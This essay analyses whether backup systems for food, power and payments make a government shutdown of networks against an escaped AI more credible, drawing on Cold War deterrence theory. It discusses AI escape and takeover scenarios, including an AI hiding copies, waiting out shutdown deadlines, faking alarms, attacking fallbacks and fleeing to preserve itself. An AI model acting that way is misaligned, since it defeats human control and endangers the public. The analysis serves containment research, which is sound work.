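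No experiment has tested whether fallbacks make drastic containment more credible, but an episode in June 2026 shows how quickly a government may act when a shutdown causes little disruption. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, three days after the company released one of them to the public. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do so. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do comparable things.

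If Anthropic was right about the alternatives, the order did fairly little harm to users, and the government acted on evidence that would not have justified cutting off a city's electricity. This fits Gruetzemacher's expectation. But the order affected only two products of one company, so it is weak evidence of how a president would decide whether to order a blackout.

People also sometimes fail to act even when acting would do little harm. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, describes an accident in February 2026 in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his shirt caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, which they needed no permission to use. He died ten days later. Officials have duties that passers-by don't, but they too may each assume that someone else will decide. In 2021 the Texas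 grid operator cut off customers within minutes, even though the cuts were dangerous, because doing so was its job. Giving somebody the job of deciding on containment may therefore matter as much as reducing the harm containment would do.

### When the shutdown would not work anyway

A more pessimistic view is that the main obstacles are technical and legal, rather than leaders' reluctance. Vermeer doubts that any worldwide technical measure would reliably stop an AI that had already spread, and Colgan and colleagues doubt that American officials could lawfully cut its power in time. If they are right, money spent on fallbacks would make people safer in an outage without making the threat of a shutdown much more believable.

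The rule supports this when e is very small. In the original example, a shutdown that prevented less than a tenth of the loss would have a threshold above 1, so it would not be justified even if the threat were certain. If an AI had spread so widely that a shutdown would prevent only 2 percent of the loss, the threshold would be 5. Halving the shutdown's harm would reduce the threshold to 2.5, and leaders should still refuse.

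Perez's data on smaller incidents also point to obstacles other than fear of side effects. He had two language models from different companies independently code about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80 percent of them, nobody stopped the system. Where somebody could have done so, the main thing missing was legal authority in cases such as fraud and deepfakes, and technical capacity in cases involving vehicles, robots and AI agents. The analysis sorted obstacles only into those two kinds, so it can't show how often worry about the consequences held people back. Few of the cases would have required harming the public to stop the AI.

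However, the harm from a shutdown could also limit its effectiveness. The search for copies would be slow without the internet, and investigators might have only as long as the population could hold out. A country that had to reconnect after five days might remove a tenth of the copies, while one that could manage for eight weeks might remove most of them. Fallbacks would then raise e as well as lower C. They could also make legislators more willing to grant the powers that Colgan and colleagues find missing, since a vote for an emergency shutdown is easier to defend if hospitals have fuel and shops can sell food.

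Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, accepts that a complete worldwide network shutdown would be particularly difficult but thinks a partial one could still disrupt the AI. Fallbacks matter most for partial shutdowns. In the example, a shutdown that would prevent 8 percent of the loss has a threshold of 1.25, so no leader should order it. If fallbacks halve the shutdown's harm, the threshold falls to 0.625, and strong evidence would be enough to justify it.

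### Fallbacks that shelter the AI

Fallbacks that keep a digital service running give the AI somewhere to survive, while those that replace the service with something simpler do not. The table gives rough judgements for fallbacks described earlier.

| Fallback | Benefit to the public | What it leaves for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, stored food, hand-operated valves | Days to weeks of basic supplies | Nothing to run on |
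| Offline card payments | About a week of essential shopping | Very little, since terminals only store payments |
| Power left on while networks are off | Avoids most of the deaths | Working computers that can't easily reach one another |
| Live "islands" of the grid | Hospitals, pumps and charged batteries | Any infected machine inside the island |
| A separate payment network | Months of ordinary trade | A link between most shops and banks, if the AI gets in |
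| Internet access for approved users | Relief for favoured groups | A way out of the country |

A government trying to get the most from its fallbacks would therefore start with the upper rows. Under the rule, a fallback helps only if it cuts the harm, C, by a larger fraction than it cuts the effectiveness, e. A fallback that reduced harm by 30 percent and effectiveness by 10 percent would lower the threshold modestly, from 0.2 to about 0.16. One that reduced harm by 10 percent and effectiveness by 30 percent would raise it to about 0.26.

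Leaving the power on is the hardest case to judge. It prevents far more deaths than anything else in the table, and an AI confined to isolated machines can't do much until somebody reconnects them. But the AI could keep working inside a data centre or a robot factory, and it might communicate by satellite. Authorities could reduce the risk by blacking out known data centres while keeping the power on in homes, but this again depends on knowing where the AI is.

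### The trouble with a 72-hour plan

In March 2025 the European Commission encouraged EU households to keep enough supplies for 72 hours. That is sensible for a storm or an ordinary blackout, but a search for hidden copies of an AI could last weeks.

Suppose an outage does 20 units of harm a day without fallbacks, and a 72-hour plan cuts this to 5 for the first three days. Leaders who expect the shutdown to last only three days would expect 15 units of harm. With eL at 500, their threshold is 0.03. If the search takes three weeks instead, the harm is 375 and the threshold should have been 0.75. Without any plan it would have been 0.84. The plan therefore lowers the threshold for a three-week shutdown only slightly, but it could persuade leaders who expect a three-day one to order it on very thin evidence.

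On the fourth day, they would then probably have to choose between letting the harm quadruple and reconnecting before neutralization was complete. If the limit were published, an AI willing to wait would also know how long it had to hide.

A short fallback would still save lives in the more likely disasters for which governments designed it, but treating it as preparation for a longer shutdown is dangerous. Before ordering a shutdown, governments could estimate how long the search would take and check that the supplies for each essential service would outlast it.

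### False alarms

A lower threshold for shutting down means acting on weaker evidence, and so acting wrongly more often. Suppose a government receives 20 separate alarms over some years, each with a 15 percent chance of being real. On average, three are real and 17 are false. If the government does nothing, the expected loss is 3,000 units. If it shuts down every time, with fallbacks that halve the harm of a shutdown, the shutdowns cause 1,000 units of harm and the real threats still cause 1,500. The total of 2,500 is lower, so the rule favours shutting down all 20 times, even though about 17 of the alarms are false.

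No elected government would survive that, and the public would probably stop cooperating long before the twentieth shutdown. Shops would ignore the order and engineers would hesitate to carry it out. Each false alarm would make later shutdowns less effective, and the calculation leaves this out. Critics are right that making shutdowns less disruptive could exhaust the people who carry them out.

An adversary could also cause false alarms on purpose, and would have more reason to if a shutdown were easy to trigger. A hostile state that wanted to damage a country's economy might fake the signs of an escaped AI so that the government orders a shutdown. An AI might do the same to learn how the authorities respond, or to make them disregard a later warning.

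Companies already face a small version of this problem. OpenAI told 31 members of Congress in September 2026 that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to check whether an alert is genuine (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*). That is little time even for a company examining its own models, and mistakenly shutting down the grid would kill people rather than just interrupt a product.

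Gruetzemacher writes that if nobody could reach the people in charge of the infrastructure, protocols might have to make shutdown the default until other orders arrived. This would prevent an AI from blocking the decision by cutting communications, but it would be particularly exposed to false alarms. Storms and careless router upgrades cut communications too, and the Rogers outage in Canada would have looked much like an attack to operators in some control rooms. Any such default would need a long delay and several independent signs of an attack before it took effect.

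Fallbacks also offer a partial remedy. If a region can manage without networks for a day with little harm, officials can disconnect it briefly, look for evidence and reconnect it if they find nothing. The findings would raise or lower p before anyone had to consider a blackout. This would work only if investigators could learn something useful within the day, which is doubtful if the AI has already stopped any detectable activity.

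### Political abuse

Fallbacks that make it easier for a government to switch off networks in an AI emergency also make it easier to do so for other reasons. Iran's shutdown in spring 2026 is the clearest example. The authorities could keep the country off the global internet for almost three months partly because domestic services and bank cards kept working and favoured users kept their access. These fallbacks helped sustain a shutdown that served the state's security rather than the public's.

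Democracies have weaker safeguards here than one might expect. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the Anthropic order showed the federal government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. Perez notes that a presidential order signed a week earlier had recognised the risks of frontier AI but gave no basis for the Anthropic order. The government let Anthropic restore its models in stages, ending on 1 July, after the company trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Perez thinks existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged, conditional reopening. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies he surveyed, only seven had binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explained who should coordinate the stop or when operation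 could resume.

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act if an AI had caused ten or more deaths or over $100 million in damage, was concealing its abilities or evading a shutdown, or threatened national security, according to FindLaw. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that a company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. These triggers are reasonable for one company's model but would be far too low for drastic containment, since on the minister's estimate Iran's internet shutdown did $100 million of damage about every three days. The national security trigger is also broad enough to cover a political quarrel with a developer.

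Technology companies have asked for objective and transparent rules that political pressure can't bend, according to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*. They have a commercial interest in limiting shutdown powers, but the same rules would protect the public. The law could make an order expire after a few days unless a court or legislature renewed it, and could require the government to publish its evidence once the danger had passed. However, an AI could wait for the order to expire. Requiring fresh evidence for each renewal could also end a shutdown too soon, since a hidden system produces little evidence. Lawmakers would have to accept some risk of ending a necessary shutdown early to avoid leaving an unnecessary one in place.

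### Targeted or society-wide

Many of these difficulties shrink if authorities can shut down only the machines that the AI is using. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) gives three conditions for a simple off switch to work: people must identify the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. These conditions are most likely to hold during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has broken free but still depends on identifiable computers and hasn't yet built up backups.

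By the same rule, a wide shutdown is worth choosing over a targeted one when p exceeds the extra harm it does divided by the extra loss it prevents. In the table, a targeted shutdown does 5 units of harm and a wide one does 100, and L is still 1,000.

| Situation | Share prevented, targeted | Share prevented, wide | Probability that justifies the targeted shutdown | Probability that justifies going wide instead |
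|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in a few known data centres | 0.4 | 0.5 | About 0.01 | 0.95 |
| AI spread over many sites | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | About 0.21 |
| AI spread, and fallbacks halve the harm of a wide shutdown | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

While the AI is in only a few buildings, leaders would need to be nearly certain of the threat before ordering a wide shutdown. Halving the harm of that shutdown would lower the probability they require only to 0.45, so society-wide fallbacks would rarely change the decision. Fallbacks matter much more once the AI has spread. Early detection and wide fallbacks are therefore partly substitutes, and a government with a limited budget should probably pay for detection and targeted shutdowns first. Targeted shutdowns do so little harm that officials can order them on slight suspicion.

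*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that turning off an AI that is part of power grids, communications and finance could itself do civilisation-wide damage. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, and to consider beforehand whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. A utility that can run without its AI supplier limits the effects of such a shutdown. Fallbacks of this kind are easier to justify than stockpiling months of food, because they would help in the most likely emergencies and would not give the AI new places to run.

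### Shelters and nuclear threats

American strategists had a similar argument during the Cold War about whether civil defence made nuclear threats more believable. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, but Soviet leaders might doubt that a president would start a nuclear war over Europe if it meant losing most American cities.

Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that the promise to defend Europe was believable only if the United States could survive keeping it. He listed outcomes ranging from 2 million to 160 million American deaths and insisted that the difference between them mattered. He reported that when he asked Americans how many deaths they would accept to keep that promise, most answered between 10 and 60 million. Shelters and evacuation plans could bring the likely number of deaths into that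 range. Evacuating cities during a crisis would also show Soviet leaders that the president was serious. Gruetzemacher's argument has the same form, with a shutdown in place of a war.

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that a threat could be credible even if the side making it would not survive carrying it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he described threats that leave "something to chance", in which a leader takes steps that might get out of hand and so doesn't have to be willing to choose catastrophe. A government could apply this by cutting a few networks and leaving the AI unsure where it would stop. Schelling also argued that the nuclear balance was most stable when each side's weapons were safe from attack. A country that protected its people while threatening the other side's weapons could look as if it was preparing to strike first.

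The political scientist Robert Jervis attacked Kahn's position more directly in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). Each superpower could destroy the other whatever shelters they built, so he thought modest reductions in the death toll wouldn't change a leader's decision. He thought credibility depended on how much each side cared about what was at stake. In the rule's terms, if C is 1,200 and eL is 500, halving C still leaves the threshold above 1.

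The public was also unconvinced. In 1982 the Reagan administration asked for about $4.2 billion over seven years, mostly for plans to move people out of cities during a crisis. Congress provided only part of the money, and many towns and cities refused to take part. Doctors and scientists argued that the plans encouraged a false belief that a nuclear war was survivable. A Pentagon official added to the doubts by telling a journalist that everyone would survive if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

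We can't tell from history who was right, because no superpower built enough shelters to test the idea. Two studies in a 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* come closest, though neither measured civil defence. Matthew Kroenig compared 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with more weapons was more likely to prevail, which he explained partly by its lower expected losses in a war. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that those made by nuclear states succeeded no more often than those made by other states.

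The analogy is closest for long blackouts. A national power cut lasting months might do so much harm that halving it would make no difference, as Jervis argued about nuclear war. A network shutdown of a week or two would do little enough harm for Kahn's reasoning to apply. Soviet planners could cancel out American shelters by adding warheads, but the harm of a shutdown comes mostly from the government's own order, so the effect of preparation is easier to predict. The same fact makes the threat harder to believe, because a leader who starts a shutdown is certain to cause harm, while a leader who takes a risk in a nuclear crisis may escape it.

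When President Kennedy defended shelters in May 1961, he conceded that they wouldn't deter a rational enemy and called them insurance in case of a miscalculation. The same argument supports fallbacks even if they wouldn't deter an AI.

### Would an AI be deterred?

Suppose an AI system estimates that it would have a 60 percent chance of seizing control if nobody ordered a shutdown, and that a shutdown would stop it half the time. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that leaders would order one, its estimated chance of success is 54 percent. If fallbacks raise the chance of an order to 80 percent, its estimate falls to 36 percent. But if the fallbacks also halve the chance that a shutdown would work, its estimate is 48 percent.

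Whether the drop in its chance of success deters the system depends on what it could gain by complying. If it valued continued operation under human control at 40 percent of the value of success, it would comply when its chance of success was 36 percent, but not when it was 48 or 54 percent. A fallback that made leaders more willing to order containment but also protected the AI from its effects would not deter it.

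A system that expects to lose everything even if it complies has no reason to comply. Gruetzemacher notes that systems expecting imminent replacement might take significant risks. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a similar case, in which an AI judges designing its own successor too risky, because the successor might not share its goals, and decides to flee and secure its own existence. Threats could work better on such systems if developers also made an equally believable promise, for instance to preserve retired models instead of deleting them.

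Deterrence could also change how an AI misbehaves. A system that expected a quick shutdown might hide for longer, spread further before acting, or attack the fallbacks first. It might also act earlier than planned if it expected its chances to worsen as people prepared. Any of these could leave people worse off than if the AI had acted openly and early.

It is also unclear whether fallbacks would deter an AI model. Future models will probably be trained on the public plans for stopping them, since developers use published text as training data, but nobody knows whether a model would connect those plans with its own situation during a task. Vermeer leaves deterrence and persuasion out of his analysis, though he thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy. Until researchers can test whether a model's beliefs about a shutdown change its behavior, deterrence is a poor main reason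 to buy fallbacks, though it may be an extra benefit.

### Threats between states

Governments also think about disabling one another's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state raced to build AI far beyond human abilities, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would keep every state from racing. Rivals could escalate from spying and covert sabotage to cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres. The paper also recommends that states build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would do less harm to civilians. Remote sites would also lower C for a government's own shutdowns.

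Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat is not credible. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither would know when to attack, because progress comes in many small steps. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also questions whether rivals could see one another's progress reliably enough. But states could act on a threat even if it is unstable or unwise, and Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a rival to gain a sudden, decisive advantage might still be tempted to undermine its AI projects.

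Mazarr would replace the threat with restraint, better intelligence and resilience, including preparations for running society "in degraded modes". He compares this with the secure second strike of the Cold War, which made a surprise attack pointless because the victim could still retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race.

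These proposals use "resilience" for two things that can conflict in an emergency. Fallbacks for food, power and payments make a shutdown easier to bear. Hiding, dispersing and hardening data centres, which Mazarr recommends as protection against foreign attack, could make an AI inside them harder to shut down. A site with its own generators and guarded entrances would withstand a rival's sabotage, but it would also withstand the local utility's attempt to cut its power if an AI had deceived or coerced its operators. Governments that protect data centres this way would need a physical way to switch them off that only they controlled and that a rival couldn't seize.

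Fallbacks can also worry other countries. A state that could live without its grid for weeks would lose less from retaliation, so its threats to attack a rival's grid would be more believable, as Kahn would have predicted. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned critique of the Rideout strategy, warns that Beijing could see American hardening as preparation for a technological breakout. This worry seems stronger for missile defences or hidden data centres than for grain stores and paper ledgers, which are hard to mistake for weapons. Still, a government that suddenly cut its own networks during a crisis might alarm its rivals as much as evacuating its cities would have in 1962. It could reduce the danger by explaining its plans to rivals years beforehand and keeping a direct line open during the shutdown.

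Fallbacks abroad may matter even more for containment than fallbacks at home. An AI that had spread across borders could survive in any country that refused to join a shutdown, and a government that couldn't feed its cities without networks would have good reason to refuse. Richer countries could help such governments store fuel, grain and medicine in advance. That would reduce the harm of a joint shutdown and, unlike most fallbacks at home, make the shutdown more effective by leaving the AI fewer places to survive.
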